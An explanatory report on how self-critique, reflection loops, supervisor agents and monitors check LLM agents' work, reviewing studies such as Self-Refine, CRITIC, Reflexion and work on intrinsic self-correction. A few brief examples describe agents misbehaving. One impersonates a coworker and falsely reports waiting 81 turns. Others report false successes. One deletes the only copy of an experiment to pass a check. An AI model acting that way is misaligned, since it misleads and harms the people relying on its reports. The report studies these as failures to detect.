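# Self-critique, supervisors and monitors in LLM agent systems: how they work and what they gain

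## What do self-critique, supervisors and monitors do in an agent system?

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that repeatedly takes actions with software tools and reads the results until it judges the task finished. Many agent systems also check the work. In self-critique, the model criticises its own output and revises it. A supervisor is a second agent that watches the first and can change what it does. A monitor is ordinary code or another model that watches a run for errors, loops and lack of progress. Developers add these checks because agents now take on long-horizon tasks, which have dozens or hundreds of dependent steps, and an early mistake can spoil every step after it.

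### The loop and the software around it

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug in an online shop that charges customers twice if they press "Pay" twice. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle such an agent goes through, using OpenAI's Codex CLI as the example. The software sends the model a prompt with instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run the tests, or a final message to the user, which ends the loop. After a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

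So the stopping decision belongs to the model, and in the plain loop nothing else has to confirm that the bug is gone.

The harness is the software around the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it by what it controls: what the model sees, which tools it may call, when validation runs, how the system recovers from failures and when execution may stop. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), a harness usually includes a component that checks whether the agent accomplished the task, so that the system doesn't have to rely on the model's own report. In a coding harness, the agent typically compiles the code, runs the tests and corrects its work before presenting a result, according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026). The same paper warns that harnesses become outdated quickly. Newer models can do without help what once needed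 extra software, and developers now train models with particular harnesses in place, so a check that helped a 2023 model may add little to a 2026 model.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every action and observation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes it from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end of the attempt. For example, a flight-booking agent may finish by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. A false success is a failed run that the agent reports as complete.

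### Why errors matter more on long tasks

If each step succeeds independently with probability p and nothing repairs a failed step, the chance that n steps all succeed is pⁿ. At 99% per step, ten steps all succeed about 90% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. The chance falls below 50% at 69 steps (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*). At 99.9% per step, it falls below 50% at 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes that once accuracy per step is high, a small further gain makes much longer tasks feasible.

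A check changes the error rate per step. If an agent gets 1% of steps wrong, a check that catches and repairs half of those errors lowers the rate to 0.5% and raises the chance of a 100-step run without errors from 37% to 61%. But checks also raise false alarms. If these lead the same check to spoil one correct step in 200, it adds almost as many errors as it removes, and the chance falls back to about 37%.

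Real runs don't fit the formula exactly, because errors in them are far from independent. The best recent measurements come from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Human annotators marked the first mistake in each of 2,518 trajectories from agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, where agents worked in a terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this clustering probably occurs because agents make more errors on hard tasks. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. Without an error message, they caught the mistake in about one run in seven.

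An agent's ability to recover from errors matters as much as how often it makes them. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. Each step has a 3% chance of contaminating a clean run and a 5% chance of causing a contaminated run to fail. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if contaminated runs never recover, compared with about 60% if they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step. The parameters are invented, but it seems right that a check can be worth running because it helps an agent recover.

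The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent compounding of errors as a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law. It finds that long runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict the trigger. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows that decay is not inevitable if a task is cut into the smallest possible steps and errors are corrected at each one. The steps must be so small that the model is likely to produce the right answer and no wrong answer is more likely, and few bug repairs can be divided that way.

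### Three ways to check a bug repair

Suppose the agent in the online shop has edited the payment page so that the button goes grey after one click. The patch looks sensible, but the server still accepts a second request if the customer's browser sends one after a timeout.

In the simplest arrangement, called a reflection loop, the harness prompts the agent to reread its patch, list any faults, and revise it before stopping. Self-Refine and Reflexion are the best-known early versions. Self-Refine revises an answer in this way, while Reflexion carries written lessons into a new attempt. The agent may spot the gap, or it may approve the patch because it still assumes, as it did when writing it, that the double charge starts in the browser.

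A supervisor agent reads the trajectory while the first agent, the worker, is still working. Suppose the worker opens the server log at step 12, and it shows two accepted requests for one order. The supervisor can tell the worker to stop working on the page and look at the server, or it can reassign the task.

A monitor can be much simpler and still be useful. Suppose the worker runs the test command, gets an error saying that the test database is unreachable, changes a line of code and runs the same command again, repeating this five times. A few lines of ordinary code can count identical commands with identical errors and raise a flag. A counter may well work better here than a language model, since *AgentProcessBench* (2026) lists repeated failed actions among the faults that model-based graders miss in long trajectories.

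Wang and colleagues describe one such loop. An agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, for a repository address through a company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

### Who checks, when, and with what in view

Papers use the words "critic", "reviewer", "supervisor" and "verifier" loosely, and two systems with the same label can have little in common. It is better to sort systems by who does the checking, when the check happens, and what the checker can see. The checker can be the same model in the same context, the same model in a fresh context, another model, or a program. It can run during the task, before the agent stops, or between attempts. It can see text alone, or also test results and the state of the world.

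| Check on the bug repair | Who | When | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent rereads its patch | Same model, same context | Before stopping | Text of the run so far |
| New instance reviews the patch | Same model, fresh context | Before stopping | Bug report, patch, code |
| Supervisor redirects the worker | Another agent, on the same or a different model | During the run | Trajectory so far; tools in some designs |
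| Counter flags a repeated command | Program | During the run | Commands and their output |
| Test suite runs on the patch | Program | Before stopping | Behaviour of the code |
| Agent writes lessons after a failed attempt | Same model | Between attempts | Trajectory and test results |

The first question matters because a checker can share the worker's blind spots. Starting the checker in a fresh context removes the worker's chain of reasoning, but a checker that runs on the same model keeps that model's habits, so a fresh context alone is not enough. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), fresh instances of GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed patches written by the same model and predicted a 73% success rate, while the actual rate was 35%.

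A check during a run can catch an error before the agent wastes the remaining steps, but it can also interrupt an agent that was on the right track. Checking between attempts avoids interruptions, but the agent has to finish at least one whole attempt before the check can help.

The information available to the checker may matter most. Rahman and colleagues found that software-engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in their own reasoning in 76% of cases, yet solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the error and passing tests confirmed the repair. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of their tasks, in an environment that gave them much less feedback. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate feedback as the cause. Harness design seems to matter less, because the differences in how agents failed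 across the study's four harnesses followed the tasks and domains on which each harness had run.

### Feedback and graders

The third question leads to a distinction used throughout the literature, between intrinsic self-correction and correction with external feedback. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own work without outside information. External feedback is information the model did not produce, such as test results, tool output, search results or database contents. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) organizes its survey of early work around this distinction, because experiments with and without external feedback had both been called "self-correction" and seemed to contradict each other. The survey also separates out experiments that gave the model the correct answers or told it when it was wrong, which is external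 feedback that an agent working on a new bug does not have.

Some checks are only partly external. If the coding agent writes its own test for the double charge, the test result is external, but the model chose what to test. A test that clicks the grey button will pass even though the server will still charge twice.

External feedback also has to affect what agents decide. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from two public collections. In 72% of them, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. Claude annotated the runs, and the study reports no agreement rate with human annotators, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

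Graders can be similarly divided into verifiers and judges. A verifier determines success by running a test or checking the state of the environment, such as whether the test suite passes or the database holds one charge rather than two. A judge is a model that reads the output or trajectory and assesses it. According to Anthropic, code-based graders are fast, cheap and reproducible but can reject valid solutions that take an unexpected form, whereas model-based graders can handle open-ended work but vary between runs and need calibration against human experts. Many papers also use "verifier" for a trained model that scores trajectories, which this report calls a judge.

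A verifier checks only the conditions it was written to check, so it can fail a good result or pass a harmful one. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. In a run collected by Rahman and colleagues, the agent passed the check after deleting the only copy of an experiment to free disk space.

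### Better results and accurate verdicts

A check that predicts failure accurately may not improve an agent's results. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small judge, based on Qwen3-0.6B, to predict failure during a run. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it ranked a random failing case above a random succeeding one 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, undoing actions cut the success rate of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. The same intervention made no difference with GLM-4.7.

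The arithmetic explains how this can happen. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without the check, r the share of those failures that the check turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

and the check helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulated household, an agent built on Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of tasks, with r near 12% and d near 56%. The threshold is therefore about 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of between four and five points. In the full evaluation, the most reliable gain was 2.8 points. An agent that already succeeds at most of its tasks would have lost by the same intervention.

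Vasudev and colleagues estimated that even with perfect prediction of which runs would fail, intervening only in those runs would gain 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA, while a perfect choice between two finished attempts would gain 7 to 11. The agents could take at most 15 actions per task, so these figures may not apply to runs of several hundred steps.

Rahman and colleagues tested six frontier models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None could identify the first mistake in more than a third of the failed software-engineering or computer-use runs. The team also had two of the models pick the best of several finished attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, selection by Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 84.3% success and selection by Gemini 3.0 Flash 80.9%, although Flash had been slightly better at locating mistakes in terminal runs. On SWE-bench Verified,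 a set of 500 real software issues, Flash was the better selector but much worse at locating mistakes. The selection gaps were only three and eight tasks, so this is only weak evidence that the model better at locating mistakes can be the worse selector. A 4-billion-parameter judge that the team trained to find mistakes selected better than both models, with 90.2% success on Terminal-Bench and 78.0% on SWE-bench.

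## How does a reflection loop work?

Most reflection loops follow five steps:

1. Generate an answer, or make a full attempt at the task.
2. Obtain a signal about how good it is, for instance by running tests, comparing it with a known answer or asking the model for its opinion.
3. Criticise the attempt by writing down what went wrong and what to change.
4. Revise the answer, or start the task again with the criticism in the prompt.
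5. Stop if the signal is positive, if the answer no longer changes, or if the loop reaches its limit of rounds. Otherwise return to step 2.

The model's weights stay the same throughout. The criticism can affect the next attempt only because the model reads it.

Four designs from 2023 shaped most later work. They differ mainly in step 2, so we can group them by where the signal comes from.

### Signals from the model itself

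*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model with three prompts: to write an answer, criticise it and revise it. The criticism prompt contains the task and the latest answer. For the revision, the harness also includes all earlier answers and criticisms. The loop stops after four rounds, or sooner if the criticism contains a preset sign that the work is finished, such as a high enough score.

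The critic's prompt contains examples of criticism that names a specific fault and proposes a fix. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, good criticism points to the loop and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2. Using generic criticism instead, such as "make this more efficient", lowered ChatGPT's score from 43% to 31% on a task where it had to reverse the sentiment of a review. It hardly affected the results in code optimization.

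Self-Refine raised scores by about 20 points on average across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, but the gains varied widely by task. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, its score rose from 15% to 45%, since a missing word is easy to spot on a second reading. In maths, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1% because the critic rarely found the errors. ChatGPT's feedback in maths was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. Gains in maths exceeded five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed cases from maths and code optimization, and traced 94% of the failures to bad criticism and 6% to a poor revision of good criticism.

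In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) also relied on the model's own knowledge, but changed the critic's input. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check the draft's claims, answers the questions, and rewrites the draft. In the better versions, it answers the questions without the draft in its prompt, so it can't copy the draft's mistakes. For example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but answered "Chicago" when asked only where she was born. The prompt for the rewrite includes the draft, questions and answers. The model goes through these steps only once, so the process isn't really a loop.

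Separate questions help because models often get a fact right when asked about it on its own, even if they get it wrong in a long answer. When Llama 65B listed people of a given profession born in a given city, about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. On short biographies, the best version of the method raised the share of supported facts from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. That works out to a drop from roughly 9.3 to 8.8 supported facts per biography and from 7.3 to 3.5 unsupported ones, so the method worked mostly by deleting false statements. It was less selective on the lists of people, where the best-scoring version removed about a third of the correct names along with three quarters of the wrong ones.

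If a model has firmly learned something false, it will probably repeat the error when answering a checking question. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines self-verification with document search for this reason.

### Signals from tools, tests and known answers

In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the model uses a tool before criticising its answer. The prompt for the criticism contains the task, the current answer and the tool's output. For factual questions, the output is up to 400 characters from a web page found through Google. For maths problems, it is the result or error message from running the model's Python program, and for offensive text, it is a toxicity score from a classifier. The harness puts the latest answer and criticism in the prompt for the next correction, and stores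 no lessons for later tasks. On questions and maths, the loop ends when the answer stays the same for two corrections in a row, or after three or four rounds. On offensive text, it ends when the toxicity score drops below 10%, or after four rounds.

With ChatGPT, the loop raised scores on three sets of factual questions by an average of 7.7 points when the model could search for evidence and 2.3 points when it had to supply the evidence from memory, which is good evidence that search helps. The evidence that Python output helps with maths is weaker. The average gain was 7.0 points with the output and 5.5 points without it, so most of the improvement came from having the model look at its program again. In the toxicity experiment, the same classifier guided the revisions and graded the results, so a large improvement is unsurprising. Gou and colleagues also report higher scores for a version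 that corrects only wrong answers, but a system can do this only if it already knows which answers are wrong.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop designed for repeated attempts at the same task. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. After a failure, a critic reads the trajectory, the evaluator's verdict and any earlier lessons, and writes a new lesson. One model can fill all three roles. The harness stores the lessons and adds them to the actor's next prompt. It keeps only the last three, or one in coding tasks, where the actor also sees its failed program and the test results. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of attempts.

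The evaluator varied between benchmarks, and this affects what the results mean:

- In ALFWorld, the simulated household, the environment reported when a task was complete. A simple rule ended an attempt if the agent repeated an action with the same result more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. An agent built on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated attempts.
- On HotPotQA, the harness compared each answer with the correct one and told the agent whether it matched. Later in 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues objected that agents lack this help on new questions.
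- On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, the model wrote up to six unit tests of its own and used those. The benchmark's hidden tests graded only the final program.

Reflexion is best known for raising GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval from 80% to 91%. In a more recent replication, also with GPT-4, Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MAR*, found a rise from 81.7% to 89.4%. This supports the original result, but they ran every program against the hidden tests, and their description leaves unclear whether those tests also decided which programs got a second attempt. If so, their agent had information that the original one lacked.

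Shinn and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 50 hard Rust programming problems with parts of the loop removed. The model alone solved 60%. With tests but no written lessons it still solved 60%. With lessons but no tests it solved 52%, because it couldn't tell when its code was already correct, so it made harmful edits. With both it solved 68%. The last two results each differ from 60% by only four problems, but it seems plausible that the model needs the test results to know that something is wrong and the lesson to work out what.

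| Design and task | Model | Signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine, dialogue | GPT-4 | Model's own opinion | Refined reply preferred in 74.6% of comparisons |
| Self-Refine, maths | GPT-4 | Model's own opinion | 92.9% to 93.1% |
| Chain-of-Verification, biographies | Llama 65B | Model's answers to separate questions | 55.9% to 71.4% of facts supported |
| CRITIC, factual questions | ChatGPT | Web search | 7.7 points higher on average |
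| CRITIC, maths | ChatGPT | Output of the program | 7.0 points higher on average |
| Reflexion, ALFWorld | GPT-3 | Environment feedback and a simple rule | 130 of 134 tasks, 22 points above the baseline |
| Reflexion, HotPotQA with search | GPT-4 | Correct answers | 39% to 51% |
| Reflexion, HumanEval | GPT-4 | Self-written tests | 80% to 91% |
| Reflexion, MBPP (short Python tasks) | GPT-4 | Self-written tests | 80% to 77% |

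All of these models are now far out of date, but the quality of the signal still matters with current ones. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to write programs that solve optimization problems by a prescribed method. After a failure, a separate call to the same model read the program, its output and any reasons from a judge, then wrote advice for the next attempt. When the judge had rejected the program's method and named the defect, the next attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the feedback was only that the solution wasn't good enough, the loop repaired 25 of 64 failures. Part of this gap is probably because the named defects were easier to fix. Most were unproven claims that a solution was optimal, which could be fixed by relabelling the solution as merely feasible.

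### One Reflexion cycle on a small task

Suppose an online shop needs a function that returns the second-highest distinct price in a list, or `None` if there isn't one. The model first writes three tests from this description:

```python
assert second_highest([10, 30, 20]) == 20
assert second_highest([30, 30, 20]) == 20
assert second_highest([30]) is None
```

Then it makes its first attempt:

```python
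def second_highest(prices):
    return sorted(prices)[-2]
```

The function sorts the prices from lowest to highest and takes the second-to-last one. The harness runs the tests, and the first passes. The second fails because the function returns 30, and the third fails with an error because a list of one item has no second-to-last item.

The harness now gives the model the program and the test results and asks for a lesson. A good one would be:

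> I took the second-to-last item of the sorted list. If the highest price appears twice, that item is the highest price again, and if there is only one price, the item doesn't exist. Next time, I should remove repeated prices before sorting, and return None if fewer than two remain.

The lesson explains both failures and proposes a specific change. The harness adds it to the next prompt, together with the old program and the test results, and the model tries again:

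```python
def second_highest(prices):
    distinct = sorted(set(prices))
    return distinct[-2] if len(distinct) > 1 else None
```

All three tests pass, so the loop stops and the harness submits the program. A benchmark such as HumanEval would then run hidden tests to check whether the program is correct.

### Wrong lessons

The model might instead conclude that it sorted the prices in the wrong order. It would store the lesson "sort from highest to lowest and take the second item" and write `sorted(prices, reverse=True)[1]`. Although the code is different, it returns the same price as the first attempt for any list of two or more prices, and fails the same two tests. The lesson then stays in the prompt for the third attempt.

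Real lessons can be more inaccurate than this. One HumanEval problem asks for a function called `double_the_difference` that adds up the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. Ozer and colleagues describe a run in which the model's first attempt failed. Apparently misled by the name, the model concluded that the function should double the difference between the elements, and it rewrote the whole program to do that.

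*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examines old Reflexion logs from GPT-3.5 for stored errors of this kind. In 16 of the 50 ALFWorld tasks that needed at least one lesson, half or more of the later lessons were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 lessons from these tasks named the object the agent was supposed to find. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 lessons were about a tomato and a microwave, although the correct task description appeared at the start of every attempt.

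It is less clear how much harm the false lessons did. When the team erased the memory before each attempt, the agent quickly solved two of the 16 tasks but did not solve the other 14 in ten attempts. The paper gives conflicting counts of how many tasks the original agent eventually solved, so the comparison doesn't show whether memory hurt overall. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object in every lesson but still solved only two of the tasks.

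A success after a lesson doesn't prove that the lesson helped, either. In one example from Shinn and colleagues, the agent had to find an actor who appeared in the film *Grown-Ups* and name his best-known role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*. It looked up the sitcom's star, Gorden Kaye, who wasn't in the film, and answered incorrectly. The lesson was that it should have searched for Gorden Kaye, which it had just done. On the second attempt, the agent looked up Sam Kelly instead and answered correctly.

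### Repeated attempts

Even a reasonable lesson may not change what the model does. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models tried an open-ended task, reflected and tried again. About 85% of failed second attempts broke the rules in the same way as the first. One likely reason is that the model copies the old attempt, which is still in the prompt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested this with coding models of up to 7 billion parameters. Models that could see their failed program often wrote a nearly identical one. Adding a written reflection reduced near copies by about a third, but starting afresh without the old program avoided the problem.

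*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) prompts the critic in a maze task to identify the strategy the agent actually followed, give the specific reason it failed, with coordinates, and propose one different strategy for the next attempt. The critic is also told not to repeat earlier lessons. Dixit and colleagues went further by using ordinary code to extract the failed actions and the environment's replies, so that the model had to explain recorded events. The share of lessons that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, but the agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks. The model may have been too weak for the rest.

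### Faulty signals

A wrong signal can be worse than a wrong lesson, because it may stop the loop before any criticism. Suppose the model overlooks the word "distinct" and writes only the first two tests, with 30 as the expected result of the second. The faulty first program passes both, so the harness submits it. A correct program would have failed the second test.

Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score on MBPP, which Shinn and colleagues attributed to wrong programs passing the model's own tests. Among programs that passed those tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. They argued that a test that fails a correct program is better than one that passes a wrong program, since the model may notice the bad test and leave its code alone. But *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found that incorrect details from such tests made repairs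 worse, and that models repaired their programs better when they learned only whether the tests had passed.

Much newer models still write unreliable tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four of them wrote test suites for software features from a specification alone. Claude Fable 5's suites passed a correct human-written program in 56% of cases, and GPT-5.6's did so in 30%. Fable 5's suites also caught just 13% of wrong programs, though this figure comes from seven repositories and the true rate could be from 1% to 29%. GLM-5.2's suites caught 84% of wrong programs but passed the correct one in only 42% of cases.

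Tests written by agents often produce no clear pass or fail result. Chen and Peng (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified and found that the agents' test files contained far more print statements than checks that a value was correct. When a test only prints a value, the model has to judge whether that value is right.

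If the only signal is the model's opinion of its own answer, the loop may never start. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) ran Reflexion on small models and asked them after each attempt whether their answer was correct. The smaller model never triggered a second attempt, so Reflexion gave the same result as no reflection.

Even when the correct answer is known, feedback can mislead an agent if the comparison is too strict. Ozer and colleagues ran an agent on a HotPotQA question that required it to name a brewery in Escondido, California. The agent correctly answered "Stone Brewing Co", but the harness marked it wrong because the stored answer was "Stone Brewing". The agent kept looking for a different brewery, and on its fifth attempt it ran out of actions without giving an answer.

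## Does a model improve its answer by rereading it, with no outside feedback?

Whether rereading improves an answer depends on the task. In the best-known early experiments, models that reread their work changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Newer experiments show large gains on problems whose answers are easy to check, and smaller, less reliable gains elsewhere.

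### Repaired and spoilt answers

The earlier formula for interventions also applies to revision, but here p is the share of first answers that are right, not the share of failures. As before, r is the chance that the model repairs a wrong answer, and d the chance that it spoils a right one. Accuracy after revision is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r, so

change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pd

and revision helps only if r/d is greater than p/(1 − p). Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out how quickly this requirement grows. If 75% of first answers are right, the repair rate has to be more than three times the spoil rate. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times. A model that starts at 95% and spoils more than one right answer in 19 will lose accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

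In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open-weight models to revise their answers to yes/no reading questions (BoolQ), school maths problems (GSM8K) and questions about cause and effect (Corr2Cause). On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 5.4% of its right ones wrong. Its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because 89% of its first answers were right. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 19% of its right ones wrong, but its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because only 17% of its first answers were right. This model usually scores far higher on GSM8K, so there was probably a problem with the first prompt, the length limit or the way the software read the answers. Part of the gain may have come from fixing that problem rather than mistakes in the maths.

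Across the study, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

The two rates also depend on the prompt. Zhang gave 11 of the models five different revision prompts for the same BoolQ answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, while prompts that pushed models to switch answers corrected fewer answers than they made wrong.

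### The sceptical case

The best-known negative results come from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotPotQA without search. In one version of the loop, the harness compared each answer with the correct one and stopped when they matched. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

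| Model and task | First answer | Loop with correct answers | Loop without them, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The formula explains the gap between the last two columns. If the harness stops once the answer is correct, the model can't change it to a wrong one, so d is zero and accuracy can only rise. Some of the apparent repairs may also be lucky guesses. GPT-3.5 repaired 57% of its wrong answers on CommonSenseQA, but each question has five options, so a program that picked an untried option at random in each of two rounds would repair half.

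GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also lost accuracy when they judged their own answers. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the review prompt with these two models, and none improved accuracy on GSM8K or CommonSenseQA.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how many answers a model fixed or spoilt, but it can narrow the range. After one round of rereading, GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. Reitich notes that GPT-4 had only nine wrong answers to fix, so it must have spoilt between 8 and 17 right ones.

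Huang and colleagues also argued that many earlier studies made unfair comparisons. Revision requires several calls to the model, so a fair test should give other methods the same number. One such method is self-consistency, in which the model answers the question several times and the harness takes the most common answer. On GSM8K, voting over nine answers from GPT-3.5 gave 88.2% accuracy, whereas a debate between three copies of the model that also used nine responses gave 83.0%. Although this experiment tested debate rather than one model rereading its answer, the same objection applies to any method that makes extra calls.

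Another problem was weak first prompts. One task in Self-Refine was to write a sentence using 20 to 30 given concepts. When Huang and colleagues reran it with the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. But the feedback prompt gave clearer instructions than the first prompt. With a better first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any revision, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

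Kamoi and colleagues found similar problems across the literature up to May 2024. For instance, some studies asked a model to remove harmful content from its answer but hadn't originally asked it to avoid such content. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown, under fair conditions, that models could correct themselves on general tasks through prompting alone. They saw criticism as the bottleneck, since models could usually revise an answer well if they received reliable feedback.

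They did make an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. In the Game of 24, for example, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Finding the right combination may take many attempts, but checking one takes a single calculation.

These findings are about models from 2022 to early 2024, so they are weak evidence about what current models can do. But the exception for tasks that are easy to check has held up well.

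### Newer models on tasks that are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* with much newer models: Mistral Large 2512, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini Pro. They used Gemini 3 Pro in some tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro in others because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro during the study.

The clearest test used satisfiability (SAT) problems, in which the model receives a list of clauses and must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Finding values that work can be very hard, but checking them takes only one pass through the list. The other tests used difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and three word games.

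For SAT and the word games, the model answered, then checked and revised its answer in a single second reply. For BBEH and HLE, it answered, wrote a critique in a separate step, and then revised its answer. The model received no tools, correct answers or outside criticism.

The table gives repaired and spoilt answers as percentages of all questions in each test, with the repaired ones first.

| Test | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
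|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 32.5 / 2.1 | 17.9 / 0 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 22.6 / 0.4 | 3.0 / 0 |
| BBEH, short answers | 12.7 / 4.1 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 14.1 / 2.4 | 14.8 / 9.6 | 1.8 / 0.4 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 8.5 / 9.75 | 12.75 / 13.25 | 7.0 / 3.25 | 15.5 / 9.75 | 4.0 / 2.9 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 9.0 / 6.0 | 11.0 / 8.5 | 15.0 / 8.5 | 15.5 / 8.5 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

All five models improved on SAT, where revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and on the short-answer part of BBEH. On multiple-choice questions, two models did slightly worse on BBEH, and only DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made statistically significant gains on HLE.

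Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how much the two rates can vary for a single model. On multiple-choice BBEH, it answered 140 of 400 questions correctly at first, so p is 0.35. It then repaired 51 of its 260 wrong answers and spoilt 53 of its 140 right ones, which makes r about 20% and d about 38%. The formula gives

0.65 × 0.196 − 0.35 × 0.379 = −0.005

so accuracy fell by half a point, from 35.0% to 34.5%. On SAT, p was 0.756. The model repaired 42 of its 57 wrong answers and spoilt none, so r was about 74% and d was zero, and accuracy rose by 18 points to 93.6%. With the rates from BBEH, it would have lost about 24 points on SAT instead.

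On HLE, revision was closer to a new guess. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept only 5 of its 22 right answers (23%) and corrected 22 of its 178 wrong ones (12%). If the first answer had no influence and all the questions were equally hard, the second answer would have been right equally often in both groups. The overall gain was five questions, which could easily be chance.

Some of the gain on SAT may come from the difference between the prompts. The first asked only for values that satisfy all the clauses, while the second told the model to go through the clauses one by one. Stav and colleagues made sure the second prompt contained no new information about the problem. But a checking procedure is also help, and part of the gain might disappear if the first prompt included it.

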